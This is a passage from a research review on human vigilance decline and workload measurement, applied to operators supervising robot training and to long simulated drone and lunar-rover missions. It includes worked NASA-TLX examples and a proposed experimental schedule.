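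Mind-wandering may also matter less than the theory requires. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki compared a rest with a switch to another task during a test like the one Robertson and Manly used. They found that performance held up even though people's minds wandered as much as before.

### Recent experiments that compare the theories

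Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, used feedback to test depletion against theories that attention shifts away from the task. Telling people their score might make them try harder and perform better throughout, but it doesn't restore depleted attention. If depletion causes the decline, people with and without feedback should therefore decline at about the same rate. If attention drifts away instead, feedback could slow the decline by showing people that they are slipping and helping them return to the task.

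In the first experiment, 595 students watched for a 0 among Ds and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pauses, about half of the students saw their accuracy and the others saw only a countdown. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest doesn't explain the difference. In the second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes. Both groups declined, but the group with feedback declined much less.

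The third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect of feedback. Robison and colleagues noticed that these students had scored higher on reasoning tests, and that across the first and third experiments feedback helped low scorers most. High scorers may already have been tracking their own performance. This is plausible, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after the experiment failed to show the expected effect, and the university and setting had changed too.

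So the results count against depletion without ruling it out. Robison and colleagues acknowledge that the theory could still hold if performance drops only when the attention a person gives to the task falls below some level, and feedback keeps it above that level while the supply of attention continues to shrink. People with feedback should then eventually decline too. Eighteen minutes may be too short to see this decline, but a 90-minute robot session might be long enough.

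Two other recent studies also support a motivational explanation. They found that greater motivation and interest reduced the decline in performance, and that people's minds wandered less or they turned less often to other media. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), who introduce the collection containing both studies in *Advances in vigilance research*, nonetheless conclude that no single theory explains everything.

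Measurements of sensitivity challenge both the depletion and resource control theories. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that both theories imply less attention reaches the task, so sensitivity should fall. In their experiment, people judged whether sets of four three-digit readings were signals. By the end, people had more lapses and were less inclined to guess that a signal was present, but the random error in their judgements had decreased, and the overall effect on their responses was modest. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by some of the same researchers that also found changes in caution, lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity. These results look more like occasional disengagement and adjustment to rare signals than a steady decline in attention.

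### What the theories predict for robot supervision

None of these experiments involved a person supervising a robot, so the predictions in this table are inferences from the theories.

| Change | Resource depletion | Underload | Opportunity cost | Resource control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails less often | Attention declines at the same pace, or more slowly because there are fewer corrections to make | Faster decline, because the job is duller | Faster decline, because watching prevents fewer failures | Faster decline, because the operator adjusts to rare failures |
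| The operator gets a second robot | Steeper decline | Shallower decline, unless two robots are too much | Less attention for each robot, but perhaps less daydreaming | Steeper decline, because less capacity is left to spare |
| Pay depends on catches | Better overall, with the same or a steeper decline | Better overall, with a shallower decline | Shallower decline while failures are common | Shallower decline, if pay helps the operator stay on task |
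| The operator gets a short break | Recovery, especially after complete rest | Recovery after any change of activity | Recovery, if the operator can do something more appealing | Recovery, with less mind-wandering afterwards |

The theories' predictions differ most when the robot improves during the session. Researchers could have one group supervise an improving robot for an hour and another group supervise a robot that keeps failing at the same rate, then stage identical failures for both. Slower takeovers in the first group would count against depletion, since those operators would have made fewer corrections. But greater trust in the robot could also slow their takeovers.

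A surprise bonus would avoid some of this difficulty. After an hour of watching, the experimenter could announce that one staged failure in the next 20 minutes will decide a large payment. Operators should improve only briefly or not at all if their capacity has run out, but recover quickly and stay recovered if their attention has drifted elsewhere. The period needs to be as long as 20 minutes because a short recovery could come from a reserve such as glycogen. A comparison group should hear about the staged failure without being offered money, since the warning alone might make operators more alert.

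Ordinary pay per catch would be a weaker test and probably a poor incentive. If an operator earns $1 for each failure prevented and the failure rate drops from 30 an hour to 3, the expected bonus falls from 50 cents a minute to 5. On the opportunity-cost account, the bonus then loses most of its motivating effect just when the job becomes dull. Paying per catch also gives the operator a reason to make unnecessary corrections. Paying for performance on one undisclosed attempt would keep the stake constant, as in the $18 experiment.

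If underload is the main problem, adding a second robot should do harm early in training, while both robots fail often, and help later, once failures are rare. Depletion theorists would expect it to make the decline in attention steeper at both stages. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that a secondary task makes people respond more slowly and miss more signals, as depletion predicts. It also describes a simulated rail-control task in which a second task hurt only the people who were worse at using cues, so an operator who recognises the early signs of a jam might cope better with two robots.

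Comparing operators who sit idle during a break with operators who spend the same time on another task, such as putting parts back by hand, would help distinguish these theories. If attention declines because it is depleted, the idle operators should recover more, especially if the other task uses the same kind of attention as watching. If the problem is monotony, the operators who reset the parts should recover just as well.

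## Measuring workload and fatigue during a session

To test these explanations on robot operators, researchers need to measure the operator as well as the takeovers. An operator who reacts slowly after an hour could be bored, sleepy or sore from steering, or could trust the robot. Questionnaires and reaction tests can help tell these causes apart, but the operator has to stop watching to complete them. Sensors let the operator keep working, but their readings are harder to interpret.

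### How NASA-TLX works

The usual tool in robotics is NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treat workload as the cost to a person of reaching a certain level of performance. After a task, the person gives six ratings, which researchers convert to numbers from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, looking, deciding and remembering the task took
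- Physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and controlling it took
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- Performance: how well the person thinks the task went, with low numbers for success
- Effort: how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically
- Frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt

The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of pairs it wins, so it lies between 0 and 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The overall score is

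weighted score = Σ(weight × rating) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the raw score, which is the plain mean of the six ratings. Suppose an operator gives these answers half an hour into a supervision session:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
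| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 810 |

The weighted score is 810/15 = 54 and the raw score is 270/6 = 45. By hour three the operator's arm aches and the physical rating has risen to 60, while the other five ratings are unchanged. The raw score rises to 51.7, but the weighted score stays at 54 because physical demand has a weight of zero.

The zero weight is partly an artefact of the pairwise method. Anyone who makes all 15 choices consistently gives the six scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if all six seem about equally important to them. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues warn in *Weight watchers* that this method creates problems that are hard to notice while assigning the weights.

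If the operator redoes the comparisons at hour three and now chooses physical demand over temporal demand, performance and frustration, the weighted score becomes 58. The new weights would have given a score of 50 with the original ratings. New weights can therefore change the score even when the ratings stay the same, which makes it hard to follow one person through a session. The six separate ratings are safer for that purpose, with the raw score as a rough summary.

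The timing of the comparisons also matters. Hart and Staveland wanted them done after the task or a set of similar tasks, so that the weights would reflect that work. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes collecting them at the start of a study instead. In a long session, this would fix the weights before the operator has experienced the later hours.

It is unclear whether the weights are worth the trouble in ordinary studies. Hart surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some of these, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure because it can reveal things the raw score misses, and because the two scores can differ a lot in particular cases.

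### Reference values

A score of 54 means little without something to compare it with. Grier's *How High is High?* pooled published scores and found typical values of about 52 for monitoring tasks and about 42 for driving a car. The workload of the operator in the example would therefore be ordinary for monitoring but rather high for driving.

Watching scores higher than driving, which is consistent with Hart's point that boredom can make the workload of an undemanding vigil extremely high. An operator might therefore give the same overall score at the busy start of a training run, because of physical and temporal demand, and at its quiet end, because of frustration and effort.

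Reference values are only a rough guide. Hart and Staveland doubted that people have a fixed idea of low, medium and high workload, and thought comparisons between different kinds of task were generally not meaningful. In one of their experiments, people rated the same tasks about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, compared with the 10-point gap between monitoring and driving. According to *Design Matters* (2025), the layout of the scales and the rounding of answers may also bias results. In 2006, Hart still saw no prospect of a general "redline", a score above which workload is too high.

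### Criticisms of the scale

The most basic objection is that workload may not be a single quantity. Matthews, de Winter and Hancock point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that people's ratings often disagree with physiological measures and with performance. If all three reflected the same quantity, they should move together.

Matthews and colleagues discuss two ways to interpret workload ratings. In the operational view, a score is worth having if it predicts something useful, whether or not it corresponds to a single quantity in the person. In the representational view, the ratings reflect something real, and researchers have to work out what it is. The operational view is easier to test for robot supervision. For example, researchers can check whether operators whose scores rise by 10 points are then slower to take over or worse at correcting the robot.

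The six scales may not all measure the same thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cite earlier statistical analyses suggesting that the questionnaire is not a good measure of workload as a single quantity. They tried replacing frustration and performance with ratings of emotional demand and of the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Hart, answering the opposite complaint that the scales overlap too much, argued that they correlate because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. Reporting the scales separately can avoid much of this argument, and Galy, Paxion and Berthelon (2017) recommend it in *Measuring mental workload with the NASA-TLX needs to examine each dimension*, using driving as their example.

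*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether researchers can validly average the ratings. Averaging assumes that a step from 20 to 30 is as large as a step from 80 to 90. Suppose an operator rates mental demand and frustration at 50 each early in a session, then at 20 and 76 later. The mean drops from 50 to 48. But if people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, and the 76 should be a 90, the mean has risen to 55. Hart and Staveland conceded that their numbers might not be evenly spaced. They defended the scale on practical grounds, because the scores followed changes in task difficulty and people's ratings of the same tasks four weeks apart correlated at 0.83.

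Some of the trouble with the NASA-TLX questionnaire comes from how people use it. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* reviews papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and finds severe problems in how they apply the questionnaire.

A large hospital dataset gives the scale some support. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,160 questionnaires from anaesthesia staff who had looked at patient-monitoring displays. Scores were higher when the researchers distracted people with mental arithmetic, and lower when people answered correctly and felt confident. The link with confidence is weaker evidence because people also rate how insecure they felt as part of the frustration item. Most of the displays were also on screen for only 30 seconds or less, and the researchers dropped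 the physical item because the work took no physical effort. A robot study that used this version would not measure physical strain, such as an aching arm.

NASA-TLX has no fatigue scale, which is its most serious gap for long sessions. Hart and Staveland tried one in their early experiments and dropped it. Across 3,461 sets of ratings, fatigue accounted for 16 percent of the variation in overall workload and task difficulty for 69 percent, and they concluded that people saw fatigue as separate from workload. But most of the experiments varied the order of conditions to average out the effects of tiredness, so the data could hardly have shown a strong link between the two. In one experiment that did vary time on task, fatigue ratings, overall workload ratings and tracking errors were positively correlated.

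Another group of their experiments used a supervisory control game with sessions of up to five hours. This group had the highest average workload ratings but below-average fatigue ratings. People can therefore have a high workload without feeling tired, and a steady NASA-TLX score is poor evidence that an operator isn't fatigued.

### How robot studies use it

Robot researchers mostly use NASA-TLX to compare ways of controlling a robot, giving one questionnaire after each short trial. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, Aoki and Itadera (2026) had 23 people steer an arm for three minutes at a time with either a 3D mouse, much like the controller in HIL-SERL, or a handheld virtual-reality controller. Overall workload did not differ significantly on the button-pushing task. The handheld controller was more physically demanding and the mouse was more frustrating,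 and these differences partly cancelled out in the total score.

Differences in physical strain and frustration might not cancel out for long. Strain tends to build up, while frustration may ease with practice, so two controllers that score the same after three minutes could score very differently after 90.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, faced a similar trade-off. Their operators pushed the robot's arm by a handle while a webcam tracked their other hand. Ten people rated this interface 2.01 overall on an adapted version of the scale, compared with 3.08 for one in which they moved a phone. Mental demand fell from 3.19 to 1.77, but physical demand rose from 2.72 to 3.23. Kim and colleagues consider this worthwhile for people who collect many demonstrations. But nobody worked on one task for more than three minutes at a stretch, or used any one interface for more than 11 timed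 minutes in total, and Kim and colleagues name longer studies as future work.

Such studies answer questions about the interfaces, but to see change over a session, researchers need at least two ratings from the same person doing the same job. A single questionnaire at the end of 90 minutes is not enough because, as Hart and Staveland explain, each moment's experience replaces the last, and people can directly report only the most recent. Frequent ratings also have a problem, because people judge a task partly by what they did just before it, as Hart notes. A quiet half hour may seem easier after a hectic one than it would have seemed alone.

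### Sleepiness and reaction time

Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Mats Gillberg published the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale in 1990. Operators rate how sleepy they felt over the last few minutes, from 1 for extremely alert to 9 for very sleepy and struggling to stay awake. They can answer aloud in a few seconds without letting go of the controls, so researchers can ask often, though the question itself may wake them up a little. A rating taken only at the end of a session can't show whether an operator is sleepy from too little sleep the night before or from an hour of dull work, since either can produce a 7.

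The psychomotor vigilance task measures alertness by reaction time instead of self-report. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, gave 13 students a ten-minute version. A red circle appeared after an unpredictable wait of 1 to 10 seconds, and the student pressed the space bar as fast as possible. Researchers usually count lapses (responses slower than half a second) and presses when no circle has appeared. The test is very sensitive to lost sleep, and people can repeat it without improving much because there is little to learn.

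The test fits badly into a supervision session because nobody can watch a robot while waiting for a red circle. Stopping to take it may also refresh the operator, which was a problem when air traffic controllers were tested after their shifts. The test also requires dull, sustained attention, and Sebastiani and colleagues used it partly to reduce the students' vigilance. A three-minute version does less harm but gives fewer responses. Either version fits best before and after a session, where it can show whether the operator's general alertness has dropped, but not whether the operator was watching the robot.

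### Gaze, brain activity and muscles

Eye tracking measures watching more directly. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) had 12 people watch eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views of each, while a tracker below the screen sampled their gaze 60 times a second. The software ignored glances shorter than a tenth of a second. Afterwards, participants replayed some of their own gaze shifts and explained why they had looked from one view to another. The researchers waited to ask because questions during the video could have changed where people looked.

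Some people realized that they stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. Another got bored when a robot was stuck and looked again when it seemed to have found something. These remarks fit the underload theory, but people may have invented some of their reasons. One said the replay might be making them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues had also told everyone to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which most operators don't do.

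Eight minutes is too short to show a decline, but the method could be used over hours. Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each kind of robot behaviour:

attraction = share of gaze shifts toward the behaviour / share of time it occupies

People looked at fine manipulation more often than its share of the time would predict, and at idle robots less often. An activity's score is its share of gaze shifts divided by its share of session time, so grasping that takes up 10 percent of a session and draws 20 percent of the gaze shifts scores 2. If that score fell toward 1 over two hours, it would suggest that the operator no longer looks up for the risky moments. With a single robot, researchers could measure how often the operator is looking at the gripper when it closes. Neither measure would detect an operator who is looking at the gripper but thinking about something else.

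EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, might detect some of that. Sebastiani and colleagues recorded it during the students' reaction tests and during 45-minute simulations with professional air traffic controllers. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces, measured brain-wave strength in several frequency ranges, and trained a program to tell high vigilance from low. Its accuracy reached 84 percent and was only slightly lower with two electrodes.

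Suppose the program is right 84 percent of the time, whether or not the operator is attentive, and an operator is inattentive for 6 minutes of an hour. It would flag about 5 of those 6 minutes, but also about 9 of the 54 in which the operator was paying attention. Most of its flags would be false, which is a problem for anyone who wants EEG to trigger automation. Once the electrodes are on, the operator can work without interruption, but movement spoils the signal. The students had to keep their heads and bodies as still as possible, which an operator can't do while steering a robot.

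Sensors on the skin over the arm muscles are better suited to the steering. Mbanisi, Valiton and colleagues, in *Assessment of Physical Fatigue in Robot Teleoperation during Complex Motion Coordination Tasks*, propose a study in which ten people would control a two-armed robot with a gamepad, a force-feedback device or their own tracked movements. One of their measures is

F = ∫ f⁻¹P(f) df / ∫ f⁵P(f) df

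P(f) is the strength of the muscle signal at frequency f. As a muscle tires, its signal shifts toward lower frequencies, which makes the top of the fraction larger and the bottom smaller. The fifth power makes F very sensitive to this shift. If every frequency in the signal fell by 10 percent, F would rise by 88 percent.

Such measures work best when the muscle holds a steady force, but operators move around. Mbanisi and colleagues therefore also plan to track the signal's average frequency from moment to moment and run a simple model in which fatigue builds up with effort and fades with rest. They would also ask people to rate the discomfort in each part of the body. In a supervision session, the operator could hold the arm in a fixed position for 20 seconds during a pause, which would make early and late readings comparable. All of these methods measure muscle fatigue, so they may miss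 a loss of attention in an operator whose arms are rested.

### A schedule that separates fatigue from boredom

To separate fatigue from boredom, researchers would have to control how often the robot fails, since the robot normally improves as the operator tires. They could do this by saving copies of the policy during an earlier training run and running them without further training. An early copy fails often and keeps the operator busy, while a late copy rarely fails.

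Each operator would work two sessions of two hours, on different days but at the same time of day. Both sessions would alternate between busy and quiet robots every half hour, one starting with busy robots and the other with quiet ones. Across the two sessions, every operator would supervise both kinds in the first, second, third and fourth half hour.

| When | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
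| Before the session | Three-minute reaction test, sleepiness rating, 20-second arm hold | Shows who arrives tired and gives a baseline |
| Throughout | Sensors record gaze and muscle activity, and the robot logs every takeover | Follows the operator without interrupting |
| Three times in each half hour, without warning | The researcher stages a failure | Gives takeover times for the same failures with both robots |
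| After each half hour, while the robot resets | Ratings of sleepiness, boredom and arm discomfort, and the six NASA-TLX ratings | Tracks how the operator feels, in about 90 seconds |
| Right after the session | Reaction test and arm hold | Shows whether alertness and muscles have changed |
| After a 20-minute rest | Both tests again | Shows what rest restores |

With 20 operators, this gives 60 staged failures for each combination of robot and half hour. The researchers could then fit

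takeover time = a + b·h + q·Q + r·h·Q

where h is the number of half hours already worked and Q is 1 for the quiet robot and 0 for the busy one. A positive b means that operators slow down over time even when they are busy, as fatigue would predict. A positive q means that they are slower with the quiet robot from the start, and a positive r means that the quiet robot slows them more as the session goes on.

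Suppose a fresh, busy operator takes over in 1.0 second, each half hour that passes adds 0.1 seconds, and having a quiet robot adds 0.3. A session that alternates busy and quiet half hours, starting with a busy one, would give takeover times of 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, which makes the effect of the quiet robot easy to see. An ordinary training run, with two busy half hours followed by two quiet ones, would give 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds. This looks like steadily increasing fatigue, but half of the 0.6-second rise comes from having little to do.

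The other measurements help explain the takeover times. A bored operator should recover soon after the busy robot returns, and do about as well as before on the final reaction test. A tired operator should stay slow with the busy robot and improve only after the rest. If muscle readings and discomfort ratings have worsened but reaction test results haven't, steering is the more likely cause of slow takeovers. The analysis needs to treat operators who were sleepy before the session separately.

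The ratings after each half hour give operators a short break, which might hide some of the decline. Half of the operators could skip the ratings and only wait for the robot to reset, to show how much difference the ratings make.

Trust is harder to deal with, but gaze data would help. An operator who was looking away when the gripper started to slip probably missed it, whereas one who watched it slip for a second and a half may have been waiting to see whether the robot would recover. After the session, the researchers could replay those moments and ask the operator about them.

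## Simulated missions lasting several hours

Researchers have had people run simulated drone and lunar rover missions for two to five hours, much longer than most laboratory vigilance tasks. These missions are closer to robot supervision than Mackworth's clock is, because a machine does much of the work and a person has to step in, although none of them involves a robot arm. The drone operators mostly watched and approved decisions, while most of the rover operators drove.

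### Four hours with little to do

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Christin Hart (2010; not the Hart who co-wrote NASA-TLX) had people supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched a map for targets, followed them and destroyed hostile ones. A planning program assigned the jobs and prompted the operator to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Operators also labelled targets, approved missile launches, answered chat messages and could add places to search, but they did not steer the vehicles. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) probably describes the same experiment, because the length and design match.

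Hart designed the mission to be dull. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets became available, one in each hour. Three participants at a time sat in the same room, each running a separate mission, with phones, books, snacks and a second screen for browsing the internet. Thirty-nine people took part, but repeated software failures left Hart with complete data from only 30.

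Researchers then classified what each person was doing in the videos. On average, people gave the mission their full attention for 34 percent of the time, monitored it while eating, stretching or chatting for another 22 percent, and ignored it for the remaining 44 percent. Full attention fell by 12.9 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 6.6 in the third. Combined with the overall average, these drops imply full attention of about 46, 34, 27 and 29 percent in the four hours. The small rise at the end could easily be chance. It may also have come from the display, which greyed out part of the timeline half an hour before the end, showing people that they were nearly done.

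This decline took far longer than the one in Teichner's pooled experiments, where nearly all of the loss came within 35 minutes. But Hart measured where people looked, and they were free to look elsewhere, while volunteers in Mackworth's clock test had no phone to distract them. Hart's figures also don't capture daydreaming, so they probably overstate how much attention people paid.

The amount of distraction during dull work also varies. In a later test of alerts using the same simulation, described by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, the nine participants were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the earlier study.

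### People made work for themselves

The mission required operators to use the controls for 1.9 percent of the session, but they used them for 11.4 percent. Without being prompted, a typical operator asked for about 190 new plans and added about 180 extra search points. The extra activity fits the underload theory, in which people with too little to do look for stimulation. The group that got requests every 10 minutes had more compulsory work than the other two, but all three ended up about equally busy, which spoiled Hart's planned comparison of three workload levels.

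Some of the extra activity was associated with worse tracking. The planning program followed targets 97 percent of the time on average. In Hart's regression, tracking was 0.64 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of the session that an operator spent on the controls. An operator who was busy for 15 percent of the session would be expected to score about 6 points lower than one who was busy for 5 percent. Hart attributes this to operators interrupting a program that was working well. The cause could also run the other way, since operators whose vehicles kept losing targets had more reason to intervene.

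Busier operators did better at the other two jobs, finding targets and destroying hostile ones, because a person had to identify the target or approve the launch. A robot operator's job is similarly split. Extra activity mostly interferes while the policy is working, but only the operator can help when it is about to fail. Someone who fiddles with the controls out of boredom may stay more alert for real failures, but will also record corrections that the robot didn't need.

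### Did low workload harm performance?

Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily make people perform worse. The main evidence is a comparison with an earlier, busier experiment that used the same simulation. Over a third of the people in the slow mission destroyed every hostile target, while nobody in the earlier experiment did.

The comparison favors the slow mission, though, because its operators had two hostile targets to destroy in four hours, while those in the busy mission had five in ten minutes. Five people in the slow mission destroyed none, whereas everyone in the busy one destroyed at least one. Hart's scores also cover whole sessions, so they can't show whether people did worse in the fourth hour than in the first. The experiment does show that results vary widely when people have little to do, since the best and worst scores both came from the slow mission.

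Hart looked closely at the eight best operators. The percentages below are shares of the session, and time on the controls overlaps with the time in the first two attention columns.

| Rank | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted | Using the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 18 | 37 | 15 |
| 3 | 51 | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| 4 | 31 | 26 | 43 | 7 |
| 5 | 56 | 9 | 35 | 13 |
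| 6 | 21 | 9 | 70 | 12 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 69 | 9 |
| 8 | 41 | 23 | 36 | 17 |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke or looked away. Missy Cummings, who supervised the research, called her "the person we'd like to clone" in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. The runner-up spent much of the session in a two-hour political argument with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with looked at a project on her laptop during pauses in the argument, and did not make the top eight.

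Mastracchio and colleagues take this as a sign that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That is reasonable for vehicles that need an hour to cross a map, because someone who looks back every minute and a half will rarely miss much. But a robot arm can drop a part in a second or two, so an operator who copied the runner-up would miss many failures completely, however well they timed each glance. The strategy might suit robot-gated supervision, where the operator can look away until the robot signals for help, if the robot can wait safely for a response.

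How quickly people answer such calls late in a session is therefore important, but the drone experiment doesn't give a clear answer. In their abstract, Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's requests "generally decreased" over the four hours, along with people's ability to keep their attention on the mission. Read literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention. That is possible, because they were getting more practice and a request could catch the eye of someone who wasn't really watching. But the sentence groups the two changes together, so "decreased" may mean that reactions got worse. The abstract is too ambiguous to support either claim, and Hart reports only session averages, which don't show how reaction times changed during a session.

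Operators took 8.6 seconds on average to click on a blinking button that asked them to review the plan, with individual averages ranging from 1.7 to 27 seconds. They took an average of 19 seconds to answer a chat message, including the typing. Either delay would be far too long if a robot arm requested help with a part that was already slipping.

Boredom may hurt performance more when the sudden task is hard. In Boyer, Cummings and colleagues' *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, people went straight from a long, boring stretch to a missile-defence task. Those who got it when they were least engaged did worse, and blood flow in their brains responded less. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT dissertation, compares a model of bored operators with data from a similar defence task and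 finds that reduced attention hurts performance more when the task is difficult. Hart's operators had easy decisions, because a window popped up for each new target and the symbol inside it showed whether the target was hostile. Freeing a jammed memory card is harder, so a bored robot operator might do worse than Hart's results suggest.

### Busier drone missions

Performance declines sooner when operators have to keep responding. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 US soldiers detect threats and changes during a four-hour mission in a drone simulator. The soldiers had to respond 4 times a minute in one condition and 19 times a minute in the other. In both, performance started to drop after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45.

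That is close to the timing in Teichner's pooled experiments, this time with soldiers in a realistic simulator. It suggests that Hart's slower decline came from measuring where people looked rather than how well they responded. The pandemic kept the study's sample small, and the soldiers had to go without caffeine for at least 16 hours, so some regular coffee drinkers may have been unusually sluggish. Even the slow condition was far busier than the end of a successful robot training run.

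In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) studied how people's reliance on a program changes over time. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones that flew their own routes and sent back pictures. In the easier of two main tasks, the students had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to check whether the program had marked the right tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their proportions and gun length. Each task came up about once every two minutes. The program always suggested an answer, which the student had to confirm or change. It was right 60 percent of the time for one group of students and 86.7 percent of the time for the other.

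Accuracy on the tank task fell over time, especially with the less reliable program, which people had to check more. The depletion theory predicts this difference. Boredom alone could explain a decline, since Wohleber and colleagues designed the mission to be undemanding, but it would not explain why the decline was worse with more checking. They think the theory still needs changes to cover people who switch between several jobs in a dull setting.

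Reliance also fell on the tank task, where the students accepted fewer of the program's suggestions as time went on. This is more surprising, because one hypothesis was that tired people would save effort by accepting more of them.

A little algebra shows what this means for corrections. The tank task has only two possible answers. Suppose the program is right with probability r, and a student accepts correct suggestions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of suggestions accepted, G, and the share of correct final answers, A, are then

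G = ra + (1 − r)b

A = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

Adding the two equations and solving for a gives

a = [A + G − (1 − r)] / 2r

If A and G both fall while r stays the same, a has to fall too, so the students must have rejected more of the correct suggestions. As a made-up example, suppose that with the program that is right 60 percent of the time, accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent and acceptance from 60 to 55 percent. The share of correct suggestions the student accepts then falls from 83 to 71 percent. The only other explanation is that students let more pictures time out and the researchers counted those as neither accepted nor correct.

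Overruling a correct suggestion in the tank task corresponds to making an unnecessary correction in robot supervision. The task suggests that robot operators could make more unnecessary corrections as they tire. Mackworth-style vigils suggest the opposite, since participants usually become more reluctant to respond. However, the students in the tank task had to answer every time, while a robot operator can do nothing. The students also had two hours to discover how often the program was wrong, and may have stopped trusting it. In a successful training run the robot improves, so the operator's trust should increase.

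Acting on what they detect may help people stay attentive. Wohleber and colleagues describe two earlier drone experiments by overlapping research groups. In the first, people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a 32-minute mission. In the follow-up, people could destroy a threat with the mouse once they detected it, and the decline disappeared. Robot operators can also act on what they see, so they might stay attentive longer than people who only report signals. This benefit would be smallest at the end of training, when operators have little left to act on.

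### Driving a lunar rover for five hours

None of the drone operators did any sustained steering. The best long experiment on sustained steering comes from NASA, which wanted to know how long people could safely drive VIPER, a rover meant to look for water on the Moon under real-time control from Earth. Glaros (2020), in *Influence of Night Work on Performance during Lunar Telerobotic Operations*, studied seven trained operators in a mock control room. Each worked two five-hour sessions, one starting at noon and one at midnight, in random order. Every 30 minutes they rated their sleepiness and workload and took a reaction test. A conference poster on the same study, Glaros, Carvalho and Flynn-Evans (2020), *Evaluation of Performance, Fatigue and Workload*, adds that five of the seven were drivers and the other two were scientists who worked alongside them.

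People were sleepier at midnight, with an average rating of 5.06 on the nine-point Karolinska scale against 3.12 at noon. Average reaction times were about the same in both sessions. Performance began to decline after about three hours, and both the thesis and the poster recommend rotating drivers at least that often, particularly at night.

The evidence for a three-hour limit for robot operators is thin. The abstract of the journal version, *An Evaluation of Sleepiness, Performance, and Workload Among Operators* (Glaros, Carvalho and Flynn-Evans, 2021), links the slowing to the midnight session and recommends only that shifts be "limited in duration", without giving a figure. It also puts the tests 25 minutes apart instead of 30. Three hours into a midnight session, the body clock strongly favours sleep, and a driver who got up at eight in the morning and didn't nap has been awake for 19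 hours. The slowing could be sleep-related fatigue that would have appeared at that hour even in someone who had just started driving.

If people got slower during the midnight session but were no slower on average than at noon, either they started the night faster than they started the afternoon, or the slowing was small compared with the ordinary variation between tests. Neither possibility suggests a sharp limit at three hours.

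Workload averaged 37.9 out of 100 at noon and 32.1 at midnight. Glaros and colleagues report p = 0.007 for this difference, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Seven people could hardly give so strong a result. The change between sessions would have to be nearly the same for everyone, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, although the ratings themselves had a standard deviation of about 20. The result is easy to get if the analysis counts every pair of readings as separate evidence, because seven people taking ten tests per session give about 70 pairs.

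But repeated readings from one person tend to resemble each other. A common correction for this is

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of readings, m is the number per person, and ρ ranges from 0 (a person's readings are unrelated) to 1 (they are all the same). With 70 pairs, 10 per person and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is about 13. The workload gap could then easily be due to chance. The gap in sleepiness is probably real because it is larger and people are normally sleepier at night. Estimating the exact hour when performance starts to drop takes much more data than either comparison, and only five of these people were driving.

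The tests may have hidden some of the decline, since they gave each driver a break from the rover about every half hour. Without these breaks, drivers might have slowed down before the third hour.

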